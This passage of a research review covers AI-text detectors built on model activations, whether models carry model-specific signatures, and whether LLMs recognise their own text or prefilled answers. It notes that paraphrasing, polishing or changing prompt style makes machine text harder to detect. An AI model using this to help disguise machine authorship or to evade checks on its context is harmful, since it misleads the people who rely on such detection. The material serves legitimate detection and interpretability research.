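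The DetectRL benchmark contains scientific abstracts, news, creative writing and reviews, with machine-generated texts from GPT-3.5, Claude, PaLM-2 and Llama-2. In some of the texts, paraphrasing or small errors make detection harder. When the training and test texts came from the same source, SV-Detect's AUROC was at least 99.8% in every category. However, RoBERTa-Base, a much smaller language model fine-tuned to classify the texts directly, also scored between 98.3% and 100%, so using activations can improve detection only slightly in this setting.

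SV-Detect has a clearer advantage when the source changes. The table compares the F1 scores of the two detectors in four such cases.

| Training texts | Test texts | SV-Detect | RoBERTa-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | News | 93.3% | 75.9% |
| Creative writing | News | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | PaLM-2 | 86.6% | 70.3% |
| Unaltered machine texts | Texts with small errors | 95.5% | 64.3% |

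Detection performance also depends on the reader model. When transferred from creative writing to news, SV-Detect had an AUROC of 82% with GPT-Neo-2.7B and 94% with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer and smaller model.

#### Polished and rewritten texts

Many people use a model to improve their own text, so the MIRAGE benchmark includes human texts that a model has polished or rewritten. The next table gives the AUROC for one of the benchmark's two settings, with the share of machine texts caught at a 5% false-positive rate in brackets. DetectAnyLLM is a detector from the team that built the benchmark.

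| Task | SV-Detect, one direction per layer | SV-Detect, three directions per layer | DetectAnyLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 97.8% (88.6%) | 99.1% (95.8%) | 95.3% (77.7%) |
| Polished | 91.1% (64.1%) | 95.1% (79.9%) | 93.0% (77.6%) |
| Rewritten | 91.1% (64.4%) | 95.0% (79.6%) | 92.3% (77.8%) |

The standard version of SV-Detect performs worse than DetectAnyLLM on both kinds of edited text, and the gap is larger in the share of texts detected than in AUROC. SV-Detect outperforms DetectAnyLLM only when it uses separate directions for the three tasks and 300 additional training pairs.

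The standard version did better on generated texts than on polished ones, even though its 500 training pairs contained only polished texts. Polishing probably leaves a weaker version of the same signature, since it keeps much of the human wording.

#### Transfer to other benchmarks

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also trained SV-Detect on one benchmark and tested it on another without any adjustment. When trained on MIRAGE and tested on DetectRL, SV-Detect had an average AUROC of 94.3%. RoBERTa-Large, a larger version of RoBERTa-Base, averaged 86.6% after training on the same texts. When the benchmarks were swapped, RoBERTa-Large did better, with 91.8% to SV-Detect's 89.4%.

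The PADBen benchmark tests how well detectors handle paraphrased text. SV-Detect averaged 81.2% after training on MIRAGE and 84.1% after training on DetectRL, though RoBERTa-Large trained on DetectRL did slightly better. RADAR, the best detector not trained on MIRAGE or DetectRL, reached 76.4%. Every detector performed close to chance on one of PADBen's five tasks, which concerns how many times a text has been paraphrased.

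SV-Detect's largest failure was on RAID, a benchmark that includes text from chat models and from base models, which have had no chat training and only continue a text. Trained on MIRAGE and set to a 5% false-positive rate, SV-Detect detected 71.4% of the chat models' texts but only 10.2% of the base models'. Binoculars, a detector that compares the probabilities from two related models, detected 86.7% of the chat models' texts and 58.8% of the base models'.

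When Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained SV-Detect on RAID itself, it caught about 99.7% of both. So the activations contain a signature of base models' texts, but a direction fitted to chat models mostly misses it. Much of what SV-Detect learns from chat models must therefore be specific to the way they write, rather than common to all machine-generated text.

### RepreGuard and Text Fluoroscopy

SV-Detect uses labels to find its directions and to decide how much each layer counts. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RepreGuard*, use a simpler method. They take pairs of human and machine texts and compute the first principal component $p_\ell$ of the differences between their activations at each layer. The score of a text is the average projection over all $n$ tokens and $L$ layers:

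$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell^\top a_{\ell,t}.$$

The training texts also determine the threshold.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader model and 512 training pairs, RepreGuard reached an average AUROC of 96.3% on texts from the generator it was trained on and 93.5% on texts from other generators. With only 16 training pairs, it still averaged about 90%. Claude-instant, an early Claude model, was among the hardest to detect. After training on ChatGPT texts, RepreGuard scored 99.8% on ChatGPT and 85.0% on Claude-instant.

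However, these numbers may not be ordinary AUROCs. Binoculars uses training texts only to set its threshold, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Yet the paper's AUROCs for Binoculars on Claude-instant texts range from 57% to 74%, depending on the training texts. Chen and colleagues therefore seem to have calculated AUROC from the final yes-or-no decisions. Each figure would then be the average of the share of machine texts caught and the share of human texts correctly left unflagged, and wouldn't be directly comparable with SV-Detect's figures.

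*RepreGuard* also reports that activations for human and machine texts look largely similar for the first 20 or so tokens and then diverge. Its detector did best when it used only the last 10% of the tokens to fit its directions, and much worse when it used more than about 60%. But LDA found differences even in the BBC summaries, which averaged only 26 tokens. A comparison of overall activation levels could easily miss these differences.

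RepreGuard's performance depends heavily on the reader model. Its average score was 94.7% with Llama-3.1-8B and 94.1% with the much smaller Phi-2, but 77.5% with Gemma-7B and 49.7% with GPT-Neo-2.7B. SV-Detect works well with GPT-Neo-2.7B, so that model's activations must contain the signature, and RepreGuard's calculation must be missing it. One possible reason is that authorship isn't the largest source of variation between paired texts. Another is that RepreGuard averages raw projections, so a layer with very long vectors can outweigh the others.

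Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also compared RepreGuard and SV-Detect on RAID after training both on it. With Llama-3.1-8B, RepreGuard caught 92.9% of the chat models' texts and 41.7% of the base models' at a false-positive rate of 5%. (Their summary table gives 93.2% overall, which can't be the average of these two numbers.) SV-Detect caught about 99.7% of each.

In *Text Fluoroscopy*, Yu and colleagues (2024) train supervised classifiers on activations from a separate encoder, a model that turns text into vectors but doesn't generate text. Ardoin and colleagues point out that both Text Fluoroscopy and RepreGuard are meant to detect machine text in general, whereas their experiment concerns a model's own text. They didn't test either method on the BBC summaries, so there is no direct comparison.

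### Which stylistic cues the directions pick up

The logit lens is a way to interpret a direction by treating it as the model's final activation and computing which next tokens it would make more or less likely. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva applied it to directions they had fitted in four reader models. In all four, the machine side included "utilizing", "utilization" and "endeavors", and words such as "leveraging" and "captivating" appeared in several. The human side was more casual, with words like "anyway", "basically", "really" and "probably".

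The human side also includes "organise", "analysed", "programme" and "bloke", while the machine side includes "behaviors", "color" and "favorable". The directions have apparently picked up the difference between British and American English, an artefact that probably arises because much of the human news in these benchmarks is British. The same could be true of the BBC summaries, since lowercasing the text and matching lengths would not remove British spelling. But a model that summarizes a British article may copy its spelling, which would weaken this cue.

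Vishnyakov and Gaintseva tested how well simple cues distinguish model text from human writing by training a classifier on counts of features such as dashes, formal connectives like "moreover", casual hedges and leftover chatbot templates. It reached an AUROC of 76–82% on MIRAGE and 88–91% on DetectRL. SV-Detect scored 13 to 24 points higher on MIRAGE and 9 to 12 points higher on DetectRL. The directions therefore contain much more than these cues, but the difference could still come from stylistic habits not on the list.

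Sparse autoencoders can help to identify such habits. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran texts through Gemma-2-2B and trained a classifier on the resulting features. They then read the texts that activated the most useful features and changed the features during generation to see how the writing changed. Five features worked especially well across domains and modern models:

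- excessive complexity
- assertive claims
- wordy introductions
- repetition
- formality

The repetition feature alone detected texts from GPT-3.5 and its successors almost perfectly. For some older models, such as the Flan family, two of the most general features did worse than guessing. Detection was also difficult for student essays and reviews, where the models imitated a more personal style. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that machine text is easy to detect when it comes from a default prompt, but that changing the prompt's style can make it hard to detect.

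The feature names are uncertain. A public database describes the complexity feature as responding to mathematical expressions and the assertiveness feature as responding to words about diabetes. Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that these descriptions are too narrow.

They also report that autoencoder features gave better F1 scores than averaged activations. But they summed the features over all tokens while averaging the activations, so the features also contained information about text length, which may account for part of the improvement.

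#### How much is left after style

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) address the question of unlisted habits more directly. They also start from Gemma-2-2B, but they ask a language model to describe each feature in at most 20 words. They then test whether the model can use this description to predict how strongly the feature responds to 50 texts. The strict version of their detector uses only features whose predicted and actual strengths have a correlation of at least 0.7.

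They trained their detectors on COLING, the large English benchmark that Vishnyakov and Gaintseva used to compare kinds of direction. The table gives the AUROC on familiar texts from COLING, on its separate test set and on RAID. The stylometric classifier uses over 930 features, including punctuation, parts of speech, function words and sentence structure.

| Detector | COLING, familiar | COLING, test | RAID |
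|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric classifier | 81.9% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned to detect machine text | 99.8% | 85.6% | 93.6% |
| Autoencoder features, all | 97.8% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Autoencoder features, well described only | 96.9% | 95.3% | 94.5% |

The well-described features beat the stylometric classifier by 15 to 18 points. So most of the difference not captured by counting grammar and punctuation still seems to be style that a short sentence can describe. We don't need to assume that the activations contain a hidden mark of machine authorship.

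Fine-tuning gave the best result on familiar texts, but its score fell by 14 points on the COLING test set, while the score using features from the unmodified model fell by only about two. When Dugan and colleagues took features from the fine-tuned model instead, the AUROC on that test set was only 83.1%. Fine-tuning seems to make the activations themselves more specific to the training texts.

In a narrow domain, simple style counts can be enough to separate a model's text from human writing. The stylometric classifier reached an AUROC of 100%, after rounding, on academic peer reviews written either by people or by GPT-4o. This is another reason to be cautious about the BBC experiment, which also used only one kind of text.

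### How many flags are right

In the earlier essay example, where models had written 1% of the texts, more than half of the flags were wrong. Suppose that models wrote 5% of 10,000 texts instead. The same detector, which catches 95% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, would produce the following results:

| | Number of texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 500 | 475 |
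| Human-written | 9,500 | 95 |

It would flag 570 texts, and 475 of these flags (about 83%) would be correct. The other 95 texts would have human authors.

Many of the published results are for a false-positive rate of 5%, which is too high for a mix of 500 machine texts and 9,500 human texts. On MIRAGE's rewritten texts, the standard version of SV-Detect caught 64.4% at this rate. In the mix, it would flag 322 machine texts and 475 human texts, so only 40% of its flags would be right. Even if a detector caught every machine text at this rate, only 51% of its flags would be right.

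*RepreGuard* also reports results at a much stricter false positive rate of 0.01%, where the detector caught 82% of machine texts on average. But each test set contained only 1,000 human texts, so one false positive would already mean a rate of 0.1%. Even with no false positives in 1,000 texts, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. Between 94% and almost 100% of the flags would then be right, which is good but less certain than a rate of 0.01% implies.

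The false-positive rate can also differ between writers. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva warn that detectors may disadvantage people whose style differs from that of the training texts, and they advise against treating a score as proof. Their directions associate formal words with machines, so people who write formally may be especially likely to be wrongly flagged. If the false-positive rate in the example rose from 1% to 5% for such a group, the detector would wrongly flag 475 human texts, and only half of its flags would be right.

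## Is the signature specific to one model?

A classifier that separates Llama's summaries from human ones may have learned features of machine-written text in general or of Llama's text in particular. Comparing Llama only with human writers can't show which, because all of Llama's text is also machine-written. If the classifier also flags Ministral's text, it has learned something the two models share. To show that a signature is specific to one model, researchers have to separate that model's text from other models' text.

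### Changing the author of the summaries

Ardoin and colleagues tested the classifiers from their BBC experiment on summaries written by other models. They kept the same reader model and changed only the author. The table shows the accuracy of each classifier (rows) on each author's summaries (columns).

| Reader model and author of its training texts | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
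|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97.7% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.3% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.1% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 99.9% |

Ardoin and colleagues conclude that the activations contain model-specific traces that other models only partly share. They point to the large drop when Ministral's classifier reads Llama texts, and to the better transfer within the Llama family. (The signatures they planted by steering showed a much sharper boundary between the two architectures.)

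All three Llama classifiers did best on Ministral's summaries, even better than on the text they were trained to recognise. This could be because they mainly detect machine-written text rather than traces of Llama, and Ministral's summaries are the least human-like. Suppose that on some scale human summaries average 0, Llama's 1 and Ministral's 2. A classifier trained on Llama's summaries would have a threshold near 0.5 and catch nearly all of Ministral's. One trained on Ministral's would have a threshold near 1 and miss about half of Llama's.

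The size of the drop fits this explanation. If half of the test summaries were written by humans and Ministral's classifier classified nearly all of those correctly, an accuracy of 80.9% means it flagged only about 62% of the summaries by Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share would be about 54%.

Length could be part of such a scale. Ministral's summaries were much longer than the human ones, while the Llama models' were only slightly longer. Ministral's classifier also did worst on Llama-3.2-1B, whose summaries are closest in length to the human ones. The length-matched test in the previous section compared models with human writers, so it doesn't rule out length as an explanation for the transfer between models. AUROC would have helped because it doesn't depend on the threshold, but Ardoin and colleagues report only accuracy for this experiment.

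Part of the signature seems specific to one model. The texts are the same within each column, and in all four columns the classifier trained on that author's text did best, by about one to three points. However, the reader model and the training texts change together from row to row, so the advantage could come from training on similar texts rather than from a model's activations being especially useful for identifying its own writing. One could check this by training a classifier on Llama's summaries with Ministral as the reader model.

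### Detectors that have no text of their own

Detectors built on models that wrote none of the texts transfer in much the same way. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier trained to separate ChatGPT's answers from human ones reached an AUROC of 97.6–99.3% on five other models, as long as the type of question stayed the same. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) reports that detectors trained on ChatGPT's text can detect text by ChatGLM, another chat model, more easily than ChatGPT's own. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's detector, which uses GPT-Neo-2.7B as its reader model, averaged an F1 above 92% on each source model left out of its training. A classifier can therefore learn a general machine signal from human text and the text of a single model. This signal probably explains most of the transfer that Ardoin and colleagues found.

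Models still differ in how they write. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave several models the same prompts and trained a text classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, compared with 20% for guessing. For four open chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy was 96.3%. It was still 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single short paragraph and 91.4% when it asked for plain text without formatting. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced the accuracy, so a large part of the difference is in word choice.

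Related models are harder to tell apart. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. But accuracy was 96.8% for the chat and base versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so training after the base stage must change a model's style considerably.

A classifier trained only to distinguish a model's text from human text need not learn these differences, since features common to all models work just as well. A classifier can also detect a model-specific style without having written the text, as the one used by Sun and colleagues did. Whether a model's activations respond differently to its own text is a separate question.

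### Five models read each other's answers

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, address that question by comparing models with each other. They measure a model's uncertainty about the next token with its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain, 0.69 nats if two tokens are equally likely and 1.39 nats if four are. The model computes these probabilities from its last activation, so a consistent difference in entropy is also a difference in activations, although nobody has to train a probe to find it.

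Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi) answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?". Each model then read all the answers as if it had written them. Each model's average entropy was lowest on its own answers.

It's important that every model read every other model's answers. If Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, all five models should have been most certain when reading Llama's. For two models, A and B, one can separate the advantage of reading one's own text from such general differences:

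$$\delta = \frac{H_{A,B} + H_{B,A} - H_{A,A} - H_{B,B}}{2}.$$

The first letter is the reader and the second is the author. Suppose A has an entropy of 0.30 nats on its own text and 0.45 on B's, while B has 0.25 on its own text and 0.35 on A's. Then $\delta$ is 0.125 nats. If one author's text is easier for both readers, or one reader is more confident on all text, that difference cancels out in $\delta$. When every model is most certain on its own text, $\delta$ is positive for every pair.

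This is better evidence of a model-specific signature than the BBC experiment, because the comparison texts also come from language models. But G. and Lindsey report averages over 20 answers, so we don't know how reliably entropy could identify the author of a single answer.

Llama-3.1-70B's predictions were most certain on its own answers, whether the answers appeared in the assistant's turn of a conversation, in the user's turn or as plain text. The difference was largest in the assistant's turn.

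### Size and training

The effect grows with model size. G. and Lindsey compared entropy on a model's own answers with entropy on the answers of the five large models. At around 2 billion parameters, a model's own text had no advantage or a slight disadvantage. At around 70 billion, the advantage was 0.1–0.4 nats. Since the probe of Ardoin and colleagues worked almost perfectly with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it probably relies on something else, such as the general style of machine text.

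Chat training seems to be necessary. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had about the same entropy on the chat version's answers as on other models' answers. This isn't a fair test on its own, because the base model hadn't written any of them. OLMo-3 32B allows a fairer test because it is an open model released at several stages of training, so each version can read its own text.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimization then teaches it to favour the better of two replies. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check. The table compares each version's entropy on its own text with its entropy on other models' text.

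| Latest training stage | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Little difference | Little difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| Preference optimization | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, by slightly more | Lower, by more |

The first two training stages after the base model normally use replies prepared in advance, so the model doesn't need to practise on replies it generates during training to develop the effect. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's replies may make the model more confident in that role, which would make its own tokens less surprising and further increase its confidence. They don't claim to have a complete explanation.

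The experiments on size and training stage test each model on its own text and on text from other models, but unlike the five-model comparison, they don't test those other models on its text. The trends could therefore also arise if larger or more thoroughly trained models write text that is more predictable for every model.

### The same weights in a different role

A system prompt can make a model write as a pirate or a scientist. When G. and Lindsey gave all five models the same role, each was still most certain when reading its own text. They also had Llama-3.1-70B write in one of eight roles and read in the same role or a different one. Entropy was lower when the roles matched, and lowest when the model both wrote and read as its usual assistant. The effect therefore depends on the role a model plays as well as on its weights.

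Low entropy also isn't enough to identify an author. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B was given famous texts, such as the Declaration of Independence. It had very low entropy on these texts because it had memorised them, but it almost never claimed to have written them. It claimed its own one-sentence summaries 85–88% of the time, and its base version's summaries about as often.

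### Surprise as a cause of low entropy

G. and Lindsey trace part of the entropy effect to surprise. The surprise of a token is $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it beforehand. When a model samples from its own unchanged probabilities, the average surprise equals its entropy. The average is usually higher for text by another author. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Its entropy, and so the average surprise of the words it samples, is 0.33 nats. If another author uses each word half the time, the average surprise is 1.20 nats.

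To measure how the model reacts, G. and Lindsey kept a text fixed, added one token and calculated the entropy $H'$ of the next prediction. They repeated this with tokens from the most probable to quite improbable ones, and found an approximately linear relationship:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

The coefficient $a$ measures how strongly the model reacts to a token that is more surprising than expected. It was similar for the chat model in a conversation, the chat model reading web text and the base model reading web text. The intercept $\beta$ is the change after a token exactly as surprising as expected. It was strongly negative in a conversation but close to zero in the other two cases. So in a conversation, an ordinary token makes the chat model more certain, while a surprising one counteracts this.

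Next, G. and Lindsey looked for surprise in the activations. They sorted the activations at layer 21 of 80 by the surprise of the token the model had just read, divided them into bins and averaged each bin. The averages lay along a curve in order of surprise. For several such measures, the curve for the model's own text was almost perpendicular to the curve for another model's text. Steering the activations towards the average for high surprise increased the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards low surprise reduced it. The change was roughly as large as the difference in surprise between the bins. A general disturbance would be unlikely to move entropy in both directions like this.

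They found a similar curve for entropy itself, but steering along it across a range of 0.93 nats changed entropy by only 0.04 nats in conversations and 0.06 nats on web text. Researchers can therefore read the model's level of uncertainty from its activations, but this representation has little influence on its next prediction.

This mechanism can distinguish a model's own text from text by others without representing who wrote it. The model only needs to respond to how well its predictions match the words. G. and Lindsey acknowledge they don't know how the representation of surprise changes entropy, or what else contributes. The model might also recognise stylistic habits.

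### Reports of prefilled answers

A prefill is text that someone else has placed in the model's answer. To test whether a model can report a prefill, G. and Lindsey used pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting"), and the other named a topic, such as haggis. For the open prompts, the chat model usually wrote about the same topic every time, while the base model's topics varied much more. When a prefill forced the chat model to write about a different topic, the model's entropy rose.

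They then told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance that the start of its answer was prefilled, and asked it after the answer whether this had happened. In five of the eight topic areas, the model reliably reported short prefills correctly, with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

Editing the key-value cache, where the model keeps information about earlier tokens, can test what the verdict depends on. Replacing the keys and values for the open prompt with those for the haggis prompt made a prefill about haggis match the request. The probability of reporting a prefill then fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the opposite test, the model chose its own topic, and the same kind of replacement made its answer seem off-topic. The model then falsely reported a prefill in all eight areas, although in three of them the replacement failed when it began with the first token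 of the answer.

The replacement worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, so the model must make the comparison just before it gives its verdict. To test whether this comparison uses surprise, they split the effect of the replacement into a part along the surprise and entropy directions and a remainder. The part along those directions did not change the verdict on its own, while the remainder reproduced the whole effect. A model's explicit reports of prefills thus depend on a different mechanism from its low entropy on its own text.

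G. and Lindsey interpret the comparison as one between the answer and the model's original intention, but the replaced keys and values also contain the question. If the question is apparently about haggis and the answer is about pizza, the model can detect the mismatch without using any earlier intention. In either case, the model's report is little evidence of who wrote the text, because the prefills it reported were Llama's own answers to the prompts that named a topic.

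In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a fixed set of conversations in which they had replaced some of the assistant's replies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 80%. In other tests, the models' judgements changed with formatting. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden tags that had accidentally appeared in GPT-5.2's messages as a clue, and removing the tags changed how often it said the messages were not its own. A correct report can therefore depend on a cue unrelated to how a model writes.

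### An experiment that could settle the question

The strongest test would combine the two designs. Several models would answer the same prompts under the same limits on length and formatting, and each model would then read every answer. For every combination of reader and author, researchers would train a probe to separate that author's text from the other models' text. They would then test each probe on new prompts and on models left out of training.

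The possible explanations predict different results. If the activations contain only a general machine signal, AUROC should be close to 50% for every combination of reader and author. If each author has a recognisable style, the probes should succeed whichever model reads the text. If models also have an advantage in reading their own text, AUROC should be higher when the reader and author are the same model than the reader's general performance and the author's general recognisability would predict.

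*Know Thyself?* (2025) used a similar set of texts, with ten models as both authors and judges, but asked the models to name the author. Their accuracy was close to chance. This doesn't show whether the activations contain the answer, since the probabilities behind the models' replies may be biased. Most of the models denied having written almost any of the texts.

The comparison should also include closely related models, such as different sizes of Llama and their base versions. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a text classifier separated Llama from Gemma with 99.9% accuracy, so success on that pair would be little evidence that a signature is specific to one model. The same text classifier should run on every answer as a baseline. If it does as well as the best probe, the signature may still be specific to one model, but finding it doesn't require that model's activations.

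## Can a model report what its activations show?

A language model's answers about who wrote a text are much less accurate than a classifier applied to its activations. On BBC news summaries, the classifier of Ardoin and colleagues ranked a summary by Llama-3.1-8B above a human one 99.99% of the time when the prompt included the article. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, asked a closely related model, Llama-3-8B, whether it had written such summaries. The model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own summary than for the human one in only 61% of pairs. Guessing would give 50% in both experiments. Ardoin and colleagues call their result self-recognition by the model, but a separate classifier recognised the texts.

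### Llama's answers about its own texts

Ackerman and Panickssery used four datasets of about 1,000 texts each. In three of them, the chat version of Llama-3-8B summarized or extracted information from news or Wikipedia articles. In the fourth, it continued texts from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act. Whenever they asked the model about authorship, they also showed it the source text and the original instructions.

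In the paired test, the model is shown its own text and somebody else's, labelled 1 and 2, and has to pick its own. Each pair appears in both orders, so a habit of answering "1" doesn't help. At first, the model did well at telling its texts from human ones on all four datasets and from other models' texts on three. But its texts were usually longer, and it used length to choose. After Ackerman and Panickssery cut all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its texts from human ones, though less accurately on most datasets, but it lost most of its ability to tell them from other chat models' texts. On the Wikipedia texts, its accuracy against humans went up, because the human texts had been longer and choosing by length had led to wrong answers.

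The single-text test is harder. The model sees one text, again cut to a standard length, and answers "Yes" or "No". Ackerman and Panickssery count how often "Yes" is more probable after the model's own text than after the human text for the same source. A general tendency to answer "No" therefore doesn't lower the score.

| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, CNN and Daily Mail | 57.2% | 50.0% |
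| News summaries, BBC | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia tasks | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The 52.3% is too close to 50% to count as success. The base model was at chance everywhere.

Before Ackerman and Panickssery equalised the lengths, the base model did even worse in the paired test on news summaries. Its own summaries were longer, but it attributed the longer one to another writer. It had detected a real difference in length but had no information about which length was its own. The chat model matched length to writer correctly, which suggests that it learned something about its own style in training after the base stage.

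Even the chat model did not use perplexity to recognize its own text. Its continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99% of pairs, so it would have been right almost every time by picking the text with the lower perplexity. But its choices had almost no correlation with perplexity (−0.04).

### The self-recognition vector

Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction in the activations to find out what the answers do depend on. They took 734 pairs of model and human texts that the model had judged confidently and correctly, and asked about them again as a choice between A and B. They varied the wording and which letter stood for "me". The model got about 68% of these questions right. For the 290 pairs where it was right about both texts, they subtracted the average activation for human texts from the average for the model's own. They then projected out directions linked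 to saying "A", "Yes" or "I", so that the vector wouldn't just encode a particular answer word. The vector taken at the last token before the answer worked best.

The model's verdict was correct in all 290 selected pairs, so the vector could represent either which texts the model wrote or which texts it judged to be its own. The steering experiments suggest that it mostly represents the model's judgment. When Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector at layers 14 to 16 with a suitable strength, the model claimed every text, whoever had written it. When they subtracted it, the model denied every text. In one example, the unsteered model attributed an article about election lawsuits to a journalist, while the steered model replied, "I think that I wrote this!" Projecting the vector out at layer 16 cut the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of the true author.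 This didn't affect its answers to unrelated questions, so the vector doesn't represent a general tendency to agree.

None of this made the model better at recognising its texts, but it does show that the model's claims depend on the direction. Ackerman and Panickssery also added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not at the answer position. This changed the verdict too, so the dependence can start in the text itself. In the paired test, it could make the model switch to the other text. However, the text tokens seem to contribute little when nothing is added. Removing the vector from them made the correct answer less probable in 56–58% of single-text trials, where 50% would mean no effect.

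The base model's activations, like the chat model's, project further along the vector for the model's own texts than for human ones. In both versions, this difference appears in the early layers, even without a question about authorship. But the activations correlate with the answer to that question only in the chat model, and the correlation is just 0.11 for its own continuations.

The vector may also represent something broader than authorship. The texts that scored highest on it were cheerful and conversational, and those that scored lowest were unpleasant or highly technical, so it seems to track how much a text resembles a typical chat assistant's writing. G. found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. The model wrote about 30 summaries in each of 22 roles, then judged in its usual assistant role whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's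 summaries and 0.05 to having written the pirate's. Across the roles, its claims of authorship fell as the distance between the role's activations and the assistant's grew, with a correlation of −0.88. The same weights had produced all of these texts, so its answers apparently reflected whether the assistant would write like this.

### Ten models name the author

More capable models did no better in *Know Thyself?*, which tested whether ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, could tell which of them had written a text. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Given a list of the ten candidates, the models named the right one for 10.9% of the short texts and 10.3% of the long ones, compared with 10% expected by chance. They named GPT or Claude models in 94.0% of their guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones, although those models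 had written only 40% of the texts.

The models also did poorly on the yes-or-no version, averaging 82.1% accuracy on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. Answering "no" every time would have scored 90%, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts.

The models' written reasoning sometimes shows how they arrived at their guesses. They often took good writing as a sign of GPT or Claude. GPT-5 once dismissed its own name on the list because it believed no such model had been released, and another time it preferred "no" because it was uncertain. Ignorance of their own identity can't explain most of the failures, because nine of the ten models named their family correctly whenever asked who they were. The exception, GLM, said half the time that it was Claude. The companies may also have trained some of these models not to claim authorship.

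Such scores are weak evidence about the activations. A model that always gives the same name is right for exactly 10% of the texts, even if its internal probability for its own name rises slightly whenever it reads its own work. Comparing probabilities, as Ackerman and Panickssery did, would detect the rise.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, argue that differences in method explain why some studies find self-recognition and others don't. They tested up to 21 models on conversation, safety questions, coding and summaries. Median accuracy was higher when models saw two texts rather than one, but accuracy also varied more. Much of that variation came from differences in text quality. Models were nearly always right when the other author was much weaker, and worse than chance when it was stronger, because they claimed the better text. In the paired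 test, how often a model claimed its own text closely tracked how often it rated that text as better ($R^2$ of 0.61 to 0.89, depending on the task). Quality doesn't fully explain the results, because the fitted accuracy against an equally rated model was still above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations.

### Separable activations, wrong answers

All these experiments leave open whether the information is missing when the model answers. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recorded the last layer's activation at that point. They used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further. Each model judged answers one at a time, to questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It had written half of the answers, and the rest came from people, ChatGPT or the other two models.

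For each of the two classes, Zhou and colleagues stacked the activations into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the 64 directions that capture the most of them. These directions form the columns of $V_s$ for the model's own texts and $V_o$ for the others. A new activation $h$ then has two projection energies:

$$E_s = \lVert V_s^\top h \rVert, \qquad E_o = \lVert V_o^\top h \rVert.$$

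The energies $E_s$ and $E_o$ are the lengths of the parts of $h$ that lie in the subspaces for the model's own texts and for other texts. The text is assigned to the class with the larger energy. Suppose that activations have only three numbers, and that the model's own texts occupy the first two axes and other texts the last two. For $h = (3, 2, 1)$, $E_s$ is $\sqrt{9+4} \approx 3.6$ and $E_o$ is $\sqrt{4+1} \approx 2.2$, so the text counts as the model's own. For $h = (1, 2, 3)$, the two values are swapped, so the text counts as other.

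Finally, Zhou and colleagues edited the activation so that the model's answer matched this classification. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit. "Hardest author" is the one whose texts gave the lowest accuracy after the edit.

| Model | Unedited, average | Edited, average | Edited, human texts | Edited, hardest author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.4% | 83.3% | 99.5% | 65.7% (Llama) |
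| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 60.0% (DeepSeek) |
| DeepSeek's Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 88.0% | 98.3% | 72.5% (Llama) |

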